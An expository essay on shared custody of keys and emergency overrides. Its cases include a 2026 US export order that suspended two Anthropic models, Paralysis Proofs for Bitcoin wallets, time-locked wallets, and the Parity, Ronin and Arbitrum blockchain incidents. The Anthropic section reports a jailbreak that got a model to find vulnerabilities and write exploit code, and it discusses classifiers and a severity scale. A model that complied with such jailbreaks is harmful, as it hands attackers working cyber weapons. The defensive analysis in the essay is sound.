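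San Francisco removed Childs from his post on the first day and still had no passwords. Ruby Central, which runs a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, had the opposite problem in September 2025, when it withdrew a maintainer's access but forgot about a shared store of passwords. The maintainer, Arko (2025), published an email in which he told the organisation that he had kept full control of its cloud account for twelve days. Ruby Central commissioned an independent audit, which was inconclusive because important logs no longer existed. An organisation that removes a keyholder therefore has to change every key that person could have copied.

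People who remove a keyholder should explain their decision too. schneems (2026), in *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report*, recommends that anyone whose access changes be told what changed, why, and what they can do about it. A keyholder who refused on principle needs that explanation to appeal to the adjudicator before the replacement can approve anything.

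## An outside authority that blocks a model: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer because the US government had forbidden it to serve some customers. Anthropic still had everything it needed to run the models, unlike San Francisco, which owned its network but could not change the settings because Childs had the passwords.

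### From launch to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was generally available and had strong safeguards, particularly against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

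The government seems to have started by asking Anthropic to pause the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's remark that the administration had tried this and failed. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, reports that officials called at 1:15 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

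Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick narrowed the order two weeks later. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. On 30 June he wrote that the two models no longer needed an export licence, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

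| Period | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Approved US organisations, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

### How the block spread

Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the shutdown affected far more people. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the citation odd, because the order covered people from every country who were neither U.S. citizens nor lawful residents. Anthropic then disconnected Americans too, although the order still allowed them to use both models.

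The company explains that the order took effect at once and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service can usually estimate where a user is, but location doesn't establish nationality. A Canadian student in Boston counts as foreign, while an American tourist in Paris does not. An American firm's account may also be used by its staff in Toronto.

Guessing which users were foreigners would have been risky because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million foreigners used the service and a hastily built check caught 99.9% of them. The other 100,000 would still get in, and each could count as a violation. Blocking an American by mistake carried no such penalty, so blocking everyone was the safest choice.

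The government may not have wanted such a broad ban either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the order covered all foreigners probably because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. R Street points out that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can trace.

The difficulty of checking nationality better explains why Mythos 5 was blocked on the first night than why it was still blocked in the second week. The model had few users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. American defence contractors routinely restrict projects to citizens and permanent residents, so some Glasswing partners could probably have done the same within days. Lutnick's second letter allowed all employees of named organisations to use the model, including foreigners, so nobody had to check nationality.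 He could have issued a similar list on 12 June.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, suggests that developers evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without disconnecting everyone, but it would have to collect identity documents from millions of people. A government may also be more willing to exclude foreigners if it can do so without inconveniencing its own citizens.

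### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no specific reason in his first letter. Anthropic inferred that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

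David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest defence of the order. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The worry was reasonable because the two models are the same underneath. A jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards could give the public the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and nobody can recall an exploit after the model has written it.

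Anthropic replied that this jailbreak fell far short of that. On 12 June it said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. At least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

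Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. In an account published after the dispute ended, Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported CAISI's opinion accurately, Commerce had good grounds to request a fix but only weak grounds to impose a worldwide ban.

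Officials later said little more about the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, testified to Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible motive. The government had blacklisted the company in March, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order, according to Fortune (2026). However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That suggests a broader concern about powerful models, though it doesn't rule out hostility towards Anthropic.

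### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. The company presents these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, says the company agreed to a similar set of commitments in exchange for the end of the controls.

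This settlement fell far short of the government's reported demand. According to Gizmodo, the administration wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which a number of experts thought impossible. Officials may have realised this and lowered the standard, or accepted the promises instead. They had not published a condition for lifting the block, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed a danger or bargained with a holdout.

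That makes it hard to judge how well this recovery path resisted abuse. Anthropic could not lift the block alone, which was appropriate if the danger was real. But a company with a dangerous model and enough to offer might have obtained the same letter.

### Work and losses during the suspension

The order hindered the repair. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic did not give the number of staff affected in either of its statements. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend to argue its case and completed the new classifier within 18 days.

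The partial reprieve of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Read literally, it meant that for the next four days a foreign researcher at the company could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards had caused the dispute.

Ordinary customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. Subscribers lost about ten days of a fourteen-day introductory offer. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* had reported that many plans would include the model at no extra cost through 22 June. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic included it again until 7 July for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and later extended subscribers' access to 12 July.

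Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and its partners used it to look for weaknesses before attackers did. The think tank CEPA argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting defenders. The approved organisations waited at least two weeks to regain access, and others waited longer. The harm is hard to measure, because a flaw that defenders failed to find in June shows up only if an attacker later uses it. The same order could have been much more disruptive a year later, since partners had had the model for only three days and few can have come to depend on it.

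The financial damage is also unclear. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts the company's second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, over twice the first-quarter figure. Revenue might have been higher without the shutdown, but it did not visibly collapse. The forecasting group FutureSearch lowered from about 88% to 78% its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its first public share offering before 21 May 2027. It reasoned that the company would have to disclose to investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice.

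### A veto without a key share

The government held no share of any key, and the weights stayed with Anthropic. Lutnick withheld permission to use them, and the threat of prosecution enforced his decision. Anthropic was physically able to disobey, whereas the IACR's two remaining trustees could not have decrypted the votes. A letter could also restore Anthropic's access, but it could not recover a lost key share. The case therefore helps explain what happens when keyholders refuse, but not when keys no longer exist.

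The comparison is closer for the company's own staff. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit for export controls, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is more doubtful that the controls cover remote use by customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A court might therefore reject a ban on foreign customers and uphold one on foreign staff who handle the weights. Under quorum custody, a ban on those staff could exclude every foreign keyholder whose duties involve access to the weights at once, in which case choosing keyholders from several countries would not help.

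The block was also easier to impose than to lift through the official procedure, which involved four departments instead of one. Kessler said that a letter like Lutnick's does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Those departments do review licence applications, and the first letter told Anthropic to apply for a licence. In practice, Anthropic regained access by persuading the department that had imposed the block.

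### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

At the start of the suspension, Anthropic had to work out what it was accused of. It reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order, and called the matter a misunderstanding. Officials can have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret from the public, since attackers might copy it, but they have much less reason to keep it from the company that has to fix it.

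The order applied "until further notice", so Commerce never had to justify extending it. With an expiry date, it would have had to. For example, one official could be allowed to block a model for five days, with any longer block requiring approval from three of five independent reviewers who had seen the reasons. Officials could still respond immediately to a real emergency, and one acting out of spite could block the model for only five days, provided the rule also barred reissuing the same order. Automatic expiry would suit an unexplained emergency block better than a keyholder's reasoned refusal, because an owner could defeat an expiring refusal by waiting.

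A fast appeal process would also have helped. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The central dispute was technical, and an independent tester with access to both the model and the Amazon report could have addressed it within days. CAISI had the expertise but wasn't independent, because it belonged to the department that had imposed the block.

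Such a tester would need a standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others discover it?

A shared severity scale would let the two sides argue about the jailbreak instead of each other's motives, though developers should not have the final say on their own models' scores. The scale could also tie the response to the severity of the jailbreak. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no proportionate remedies for security problems in frontier models.

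Narrowing the block could have prevented more disruption than shortening it. If the first order had included the approved list and the exemption for staff, many defenders and researchers could have kept working. If it had required Anthropic only to stop the reported technique, the public could have kept Fable 5 with somewhat stricter safeguards. A keyholder who can only approve or refuse all use of a model's weights has the same choice Lutnick had on 12 June. A keyholder who could forbid copying the weights but let researchers run the model could object with much less disruption to the owner.

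## Shared wallets that loosen when a keyholder falls silent

The Commerce Department could restore Anthropic's access with a letter, but nobody can reissue a lost Bitcoin key. Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a public ledger of payments that thousands of computers copy and check. Those computers accept a payment only if it carries the signatures that the wallet's rules require. A court order has no effect on the ledger, except in rare cases when the people who run a blockchain override its rules.

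Cryptocurrency is a demanding test of quorum custody because many owners use wallets that need several keys, thieves can spend what they steal, and mistakes are usually final. In *Paralysis Proofs* (2019), Zhang, Daian and colleagues cite estimates that thieves had taken over 980,000 bitcoin from exchanges and that lost keys had put about 4 million out of reach. The second figure must be rough, because the ledger doesn't show whether the owner of an unspent coin has lost the key or is saving the coin.

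### Three partners and a paradox

The researchers' summary, Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018), begins with an acquaintance who shared a large amount of bitcoin with two business partners. They wanted every payment to require all three partners, but they also wanted to keep access to the money if one of them lost a key or had a car accident. A 3-of-3 wallet meets only the first requirement, because losing any one key locks the money up.

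No fixed threshold can meet both requirements, because two partners who can get round a missing key can also pretend that it is missing. The cheque-signing company's replacement cards had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall only after the two partners have proved that the third is absent.

Since nobody can prove that a key is gone, the researchers accept evidence that a keyholder received a public challenge, had enough time to answer and did not. The challenge goes on the blockchain, where anyone can post a message within a predictable time and nobody can delete it afterwards. If it went by email, the two partners might intercept it or deny receiving a reply.

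### How a challenge works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share 5,000 bitcoin and Ana has stopped replying. If they kept their money on Ethereum, a blockchain that also stores and runs small programs, their wallet could be a program. Ben would post a challenge, and if Ana missed the deadline to respond, the program would remove her from the list of keyholders the next time someone used it. The researchers' version is 156 lines long, including comments.

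Bitcoin's rules are too simple for this, so the researchers add an enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs a fixed program and hides its data even from the machine's owner. They use Intel's version, SGX. The enclave holds a key that can also spend the 5,000 bitcoin, but its program restricts what it can sign.

The enclave can't just start a timer and wait for Ana. It has no reliable clock, and whoever runs the machine controls what reaches it, so Ben could hold back her reply or supply a false copy of the ledger. Instead, the enclave signs two linked payments and gives both to Ben:

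- The **test payment** sets aside 0.00001 bitcoin. Ana can take it at once with her own key. A one-off key made by the enclave can take it only after a waiting period.
- The **takeover payment** uses up that 0.00001 bitcoin together with the 5,000, and sends the money to a new wallet that no longer needs Ana.

Ben publishes the test payment, which starts the clock. If Ana takes the tiny sum, the takeover payment becomes invalid, because nobody can spend the same coin twice. If she does nothing, Ben publishes the takeover payment once the wait is over. The wait is measured in blocks on the ledger, which are batches of payments added about every ten minutes.

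Ben gains nothing by holding back the test payment, since Ana's time to answer starts only when the payment appears on the ledger. He could build a private version of the ledger in which she never answers, but to get it accepted he would have to extend it faster than the rest of the Bitcoin network extends the real one.

The researchers tested the protocol on Bitcoin's test network with a wait of 144 blocks, or about a day. In one run, a falsely accused user answered in time and stayed in the wallet. In another, a silent user was removed. Making a false accusation costs about as much in fees as dismissing one, so harassing a keyholder costs a small amount of money.

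### The enclave as a weak point

In the basic version, the enclave's key can move all the money alone, so anyone who extracts it needs no keyholder's approval, however many keyholders the wallet has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can make SGX leak data through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes. They suggest that each keyholder run a copy of the enclave, so that one broken machine does not prevent recovery. But this also gives a corrupt keyholder a copy to attack in private.

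A safer version is a 3-of-4 wallet in which the enclave holds the fourth key and uses it only after a failed challenge. Someone who steals that key still needs two of the partners, so at worst the wallet is as secure as an ordinary 2-of-3 wallet. However, it can survive the loss of only one partner.

The researchers also designed a Bitcoin version with no enclave, in which the keyholders sign transactions for every possible takeover in advance. They have to decide at the start how many challenges to allow, and a keyholder can use them all up by repeatedly feigning absence and answering at the last moment. The number of transactions also grows very quickly. By the paper's formula, seven keyholders who wanted ten attempts at each challenge, and protection down to the last remaining keyholder, would have to prepare about 3.6 trillion transactions.

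The protocol is harder to apply to secrets than to money. An Ethereum program cannot hold a decryption key, because everything in it is public. The researchers suggest using an enclave, which can keep the key secret, to release a document if its author disappears. The two linked payments are safe because the takeover is worthless on a false ledger. But a decryption key works wherever it is released, so the enclave itself would have to verify that the ledger was genuine and up to date.

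### What the researchers proved

Zhang and colleagues prove that their Bitcoin protocol is as secure as a wallet run by a fully trustworthy third party. Keyholders who answer their challenges cannot be removed, even if all the others conspire against them. If a keyholder has gone, the rest can lower the threshold within a limited time.

The proof assumes that the enclave works correctly and keeps its key secret, that nobody can forge its certificates or the keyholders' signatures, and that every keyholder can get a message onto the ledger in time. It covers only attackers who choose whom to corrupt before the protocol starts, and it treats absence as permanent.

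How far the threshold may fall also matters, and the paper gives an example in which it should not fall at all. Four people share a wallet that needs a majority, so three must approve. If one disappears, the wallet should still require three approvals, since the remaining three can open it together. Switching to a majority of those three would let any two act without the third, whose approval they needed before the switch.

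Under the researchers' rule, the threshold falls only when too few keyholders are left to meet it, and then everyone who remains must agree. A 5-of-7 wallet would keep its threshold of five until a third keyholder disappeared, and would then become 4-of-4. Corrupt keyholders gain nothing by faking their disappearance to lower the threshold, because the new threshold requires the agreement of every honest keyholder who still responds.

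### Thirty days of silence

Suppose the partners choose a 3-of-3 wallet that becomes 2-of-2 after 30 days of silence, or about 4,320 blocks.

The method works well if Ana dies, because Ben and Chloe can post a challenge on 1 March and use the money on 31 March without searching for her key or waiting for her estate to be settled. But they can also spend her share, so her heirs need a contract that protects their claim.

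If Ana spends six weeks in hospital, unable to use her key, she loses her place in the same way. Ben and Chloe can restore it by moving the money to a new 3-of-3 wallet, but they don't have to. A longer wait would protect her better but prolong the lockout after a real death. The partners could change the design to give a relative a key that can answer challenges but not approve payments. However, the relative could then keep the wallet locked after Ana's death.

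Cutting Ana off from the network for 30 days is difficult, because she needs to send only one short signed reply, which a friend can post for her. But she may be unable to do even that from prison or a remote expedition. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes she can reach the ledger. Ben and Chloe can also time the challenge to start the week she leaves.

**The method can remove a keyholder who is absent, but not one who refuses to sign.** If Ana answers every challenge but never approves a payment, the wallet stays 3-of-3 however often Ben and Chloe challenge her. Hacking Distributed lists blackmail and disagreement among the ways a wallet can become paralysed, then sets them aside to concentrate on inaccessible keys. The challenge does prevent a keyholder from disguising a refusal as a lost key. If Ana falsely says she has lost hers, she must either answer and expose the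 lie or stay silent and lose her place.

The researchers extend the idea to one kind of refusal. A customer and a company each hold one key to a 2-of-2 wallet, and the company must sign whenever the customer gives the right password. If it refuses, the customer posts a challenge containing the encrypted password. The company's enclave can answer only if the password is wrong, so a company that refuses a valid request loses its place in the wallet. This works because a program can check whether the refusal was justified, which it can't do when the keyholder's job is to judge whether a request is wise.

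To illustrate what the partners gain, we can reuse the earlier invented rate, a 2% chance that each partner is corrupt. Suppose each also has a 1% chance of being unable to answer for 30 days, and that corrupt partners refuse every payment but answer every challenge.

| Wallet | Theft | Silence blocks access for over 30 days | Refusal blocks access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-3 | 1 in 125,000 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
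| 2-of-3 | 1 in 840 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-3, becoming 2-of-2 after a failed challenge | 1 in 51,000 | 0.03% | 5.9% |

The challenge makes the wallet as resistant to long absences as 2-of-3 and keeps most of 3-of-3's protection against theft. These figures leave out theft of the enclave's key and assume that thieves cannot choose when to act. If two corrupt partners can wait years for the third to be out of reach, and there is a 10% chance of that happening, the risk of theft rises to about 1 in 8,000, still much lower than with 2-of-3. The challenge makes no difference when a partner refuses to sign.

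### Time locks

In a simpler design with no challenge, a weaker quorum becomes valid once the money has stayed put for a fixed time. *nSequence is not set when spending from satisfiable descriptor with relative timelock* (2025), a bug report by Randy808 for the main Bitcoin software, Bitcoin Core, quotes an example from the developer Pieter Wuille: "A 3-of-3 that turns into a 2-of-3 after 90 days". Moving the money to a fresh address in the same wallet restarts the waiting period.

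A time-locked wallet needs no enclave, but it protects Ana much less. With the enclave, she can answer a challenge alone, whereas restarting the clock on a 3-of-3 wallet takes all three signatures. If Ben and Chloe want to rob her, they can stop signing, wait 90 days and take the money, so against thieves willing to wait, the wallet is no safer than a 2-of-3 wallet. But the time lock does solve the problem of a keyholder who refuses to sign, because Ana can block the other two only until the same 90 days run out.

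A lower starting threshold makes timed loosening harder to abuse. *Using OP_VAULT for recovery* (Poinsot, 2023) describes a wallet for an organisation with five stakeholders. At first, any three can spend the funds. After a year, a notary's key also counts, so two stakeholders and the notary are enough. After 15 months, any two of the six keyholders can spend. Two corrupt stakeholders cannot stop the other three from restarting the waiting period. But if those three forget to restart it, a single stakeholder and the notary can take all the funds after 15 months.

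Some versions loosen even further. *tests* (mjdietzx, 2026), a proposed addition to Bitcoin Core's automated checks, builds a wallet that starts as 4-of-4 and falls in stages to 1-of-4 at set points in the ledger's future. At the last stage, the first keyholder to act can take all the money.

Bitcoin Design's *custom spending conditions* says that a wait measured from when the money arrived can last at most 65,535 blocks, or about 455 days. Poinsot's last stage falls just within that limit. Owners who want to stay at the full threshold must assemble a quorum and move the money at least every 15 months. This is a chore, but it regularly proves that enough keys still work, which would have helped Basel-Stadt. A rule can instead name a fixed date, but Nunchuk's *Miniscript 101*, a wallet company's guide, warns that such a lock cannot be reset once the date has passed.

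The waiting period also runs separately for each incoming payment. A business that is paid weekly and never combines its coins has 52 deadlines a year, and its oldest coins loosen first. The rules are hard to change. Bitcoin Design explains that the owner needs every keyholder's public key when creating the wallet, and that any later change means setting up a new wallet and moving the money there.

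The software can fail when the owner needs the fallback. Randy808 had a 2-of-2 wallet that had become 1-of-2, but Bitcoin Core did not set up the time-locked payment correctly, so the only way to spend the money was to build the transaction by hand. An heir with one key and no technical knowledge might have given up. Tools have become easier since then, and Nunchuk's *Miniscript* advertises an app that lets anyone set up an inheritance plan or a business treasury with fallbacks. Owners should still rehearse the fallback with a small sum.

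### Seventy-seven ways to recover a key

*SoK*, an August 2026 survey by Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, compares these ideas with other research on key recovery. The researchers searched four databases in October 2025 and got 13,637 results. They used a language model to help screen titles and abstracts, and checked its decisions by hand. They then followed references until they found nothing new, scored 312 studies for quality, and kept 118 good ones published since 2016. Of these, 77 were relevant to finance and described recovery in enough detail to compare.

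The survey classifies schemes by what the owner gets back.

| Type | Studies | Result of recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret-restoring | 38 | The owner has the old key or an equivalent again |
| Control-restoring | 16 | A new key or group of keyholders takes over |
| Hybrid | 16 | The owner regains secret material, and control may change too |
| Forensic | 5 | An investigator or attacker extracts keys or evidence |
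| Framework | 2 | None, as the study analyses requirements or combinations of schemes |

Paralysis Proofs is control-restoring, because the others take over without recovering Ana's key. The distinction matters most when a missing key may have been stolen, since restoring the old key leaves the thief's copy working unless the owner then moves the money or changes the key. Recovery ends with the same or an equivalent secret in 46 of the 77 studies, and many of them do not explain what the owner should do next.

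Most of the evidence concerns whether the schemes can work, not whether people can use them. The survey counts 56 prototypes and 28 formal proofs, but only three user studies and one case of operational use. The operational case is a tool for investigators who search seized devices, so none of the studies reports a recovery scheme for owners in everyday use. Such schemes may still be in use, since the survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in English. Its separate look at commercial products includes Argent, a wallet whose owner can regain control with the approval of a majority of chosen guardians and a 48-hour wait.

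In one of the user studies, 18 participants each gave physical shares to five friends or acquaintances, 90 people in all, and later tried to collect at least three. Collecting them was practical but could take days or weeks. Handing over an object is slower than answering a message, but the one-day challenge period in the Paralysis Proofs trial still looks far too short for people who keep their keys in a bank.

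### Recovery that locks out the owner

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues conclude that measures to prevent lockout often open new routes for abuse. Theft is the obvious danger, but their notes on individual schemes also describe ways to use the recovery system to keep the owner out:

- *Horcruxes for Everyone*, by Hörandner and Rabensteiner, limits the number of password attempts. An attacker who uses them all up denies recovery to the owner, as a run of wrong PINs might have done in Basel.
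- Battagliola and colleagues rely on a recovery party who normally stays offline. If that party refuses to help, or an attacker keeps it from responding, recovery stops.
- Deshpande and colleagues propose two schemes for hardware wallets in which the owner prepares a recovery credential in advance. A thief who steals only that credential may not be able to take the wallet but can obstruct its recovery.

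In a scheme by Blackshear and colleagues, someone can claim an account whose key appears to be lost. An owner who still has the key must prove it before a deadline to keep the account, and an owner who isn't watching for claims can lose the account to a stranger.

Paralysis Proofs has a similar weakness when a thief takes the only copy of Ana's key. The thief cannot spend the money without Ben and Chloe, but can answer every challenge in her place and demand a ransom. Even if Ana tells her partners that her key is gone, the wallet will still count her as present, because a valid answer shows only that somebody has the key. Removing the thief would require someone who can check Ana's identity and overrule a valid signature, and that person could be deceived or bribed into removing the real Ana.

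## Emergency overrides in blockchain systems: Parity, Ronin and Arbitrum

The Security Council of Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, can overrule a valid signature. In April 2026 it moved $71 million of ether, Ethereum's currency, out of an account linked to a theft, without the key to that account. A wallet that requires fewer signatures when a keyholder stops responding follows a rule its owners chose in advance, but somebody has to decide when to use an override like Arbitrum's. Ethereum's users faced such a decision in 2018 and left about half a million ether locked up.

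### Several hundred wallets and one program

The software company Parity offered Ethereum wallets that needed several owners' approval to spend money. Each wallet held its own money but relied on a common program, the wallet library, to spend it. In November 2017 a user took control of the library, which had no owner, and made it delete itself. That froze several hundred wallets holding about half a million ether.

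The wallets froze even if their owners still had every key, because the program that carried out the owners' approvals was gone. This affected a 2-of-3 wallet and a 5-of-7 wallet in the same way. It was a common-cause failure, and the shared library was the coupling factor.

Only a change to the Ethereum network could bring the library back. *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (5chdn, 2018) proposed restoring it in a patched version that nobody could claim or delete. A day later, an editor added the proposal, EIP-999, to Ethereum's public collection for discussion. It would have taken effect only if the people who run Ethereum's computers had installed software containing the change, and they never did.

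Ethereum's users had made an exception in 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund called The DAO. Most of them installed a change that undid the theft. It left Ethereum's general rules alone and moved ether from a list of accounts into a single account for withdrawals (Detrio, 2017, *EIP-779*). Some people refused to install the change and kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

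### The argument over EIP-999

In the forum thread *EIP-999*, a supporter of rescues counted the Parity wallets among the most convincing cases because nobody disputed who owned the money and no ether had to move. The 2016 change, by contrast, moved ether from some accounts to another. EIP-999 would have let the Parity owners use their wallets again under the original signature thresholds. Judged on its own, it would have restored access without weakening security, since a thief would have needed as many signatures as before.

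Opponents worried more about later rescues. One participant in the *EIP-999* discussion objected that deciding case by case means "picking winners and losers (and who gets to pick)", and asked how much a company in Parity's position might rationally spend on bribes or on manipulating opinion. If a majority can change the ledger for a good reason, every owner's balance depends on what future majorities consider a good reason. Further requests followed, including *Modify Contract Code at 0xfb4f9E002763b9D8A48EFcE8AB8A33e4d3bC9efC*, which involved about four ether. A commenter doubted that this justified changing the ledger but thought such an extreme case might help people decide where to draw the line.

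Hacking Distributed (2017) raised a technical version of the objection against a broader plan for reviving deleted programs. Under Ethereum's rules at the time, the code at an address could be deleted but not replaced, so anyone who had checked a program could rely on it not being swapped for another. If creators could revive deleted programs with new code, the creator of an exchange might swap its code and take money that users sent to it. EIP-999 was safer because it specified the new code for a single address, but it still broke the guarantee that code would not be replaced.

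Rescue requests also come at a bad time, when people already know who will benefit. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a voter choosing a rule without knowing whom it will help, but everyone debating EIP-999 knew exactly who would get their money back. A draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal was meant to address this by setting a common format and objective criteria for future rescues. According to the draft, such requests almost never succeeded because they were improvised and required subjective judgements.

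A participant in the *EIP-999* discussion looked for remedies that left the network's rules alone and found only two: insurance payouts after the fact and tokens representing the losses. The participant doubted that any investor would fund an insurer that started with enormous liabilities. Another wanted a deliberately slow community process that might take months or years. That would have suited Parity, where the frozen ether could not be moved, but it would be useless against a thief who can move the money in minutes.

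### A permission that outlived its purpose

Ronin is a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held ether and dollar tokens that players had brought over from Ethereum. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them.

In November 2021 the network was so busy that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, for help. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. On 23 March 2022, thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used that permission to get a fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, worth about $622 million according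 to Fortune (2022).

The permission meant that anyone who controlled Sky Mavis could meet the 5-of-9 signature threshold alone. It was an emergency path, though probably nobody thought of it as one, because its purpose was to cope with traffic. Even a generous automatic expiry of 90 days would have ended it by the end of February, more than three weeks before the theft. The thieves might still have obtained a fifth signature, but they would have had to compromise a second organisation.

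Sky Mavis had also kept Ronin's threshold low for fear of lockout. Ronin explained that the company chose five validators because some fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck. After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold to eight, so any two validators could block a withdrawal, down from five. If each validator is independently unavailable 5% of the time, this raises the chance of a lockout from about 0.003% to 7%. Sky Mavis, which ran four validators, could now block every withdrawal on its own. This mattered less while the bridge was closed, and the company planned to add validators.

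Ronin at first called the small number of validators the root cause of the theft. *Back to Building*, its later account, reports an increase from nine validators to eleven, with a target of 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. I think Ronin got the cause slightly wrong, because 21 validators are little better than nine if one company can still sign for a majority of them. The more important number is how many organisations a thief would have to break into, taking into account every permission that any of them has given another.

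Sky Mavis discovered the theft only six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The public ledger had recorded the attacker's withdrawals, but the company had no proper system for monitoring large outflows, so nobody noticed this evidence of tampering. The new bridge would require a person to approve large withdrawals, and Sky Mavis promised to repay users with new investment and its own funds. The bridge was due to reopen on 28 June, three months after the company closed it.

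### Nine votes out of twelve

Arbitrum gives emergency power to a named group and sets written limits on that power. Its main chain, Arbitrum One, processes transactions separately from Ethereum and settles them on Ethereum. ARB token holders govern Arbitrum through the Arbitrum DAO, and *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets out how.

An ordinary change to Arbitrum's software takes at least 42 days from the first poll. After a week of polling and three days' notice, token holders vote for at least two weeks. If they approve, the change waits eight days on Arbitrum, then about a week or longer while a message passes to Ethereum, then three more days. Users who object cannot cancel the change once the vote has passed, but the waiting periods give them time to withdraw their money before it takes effect.

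The twelve-member Security Council can skip all of this in a "true security emergency". With nine votes, it can change any of the chain's software immediately, but it must later publish a report explaining what it did and why. It can also make routine changes without a token vote, but these must go through the waiting periods. Routine changes once needed only seven votes. OpenZeppelin's *Constitutional AIP*, a security firm's review of the proposal to require nine, found no other risks in it.

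Token holders elect six members a year for two-year terms. The constitution recommends that no organisation hold more than three of the 12 seats, so that none can control or veto a decision. The limit is three because decisions need nine votes, so any four members can block one.

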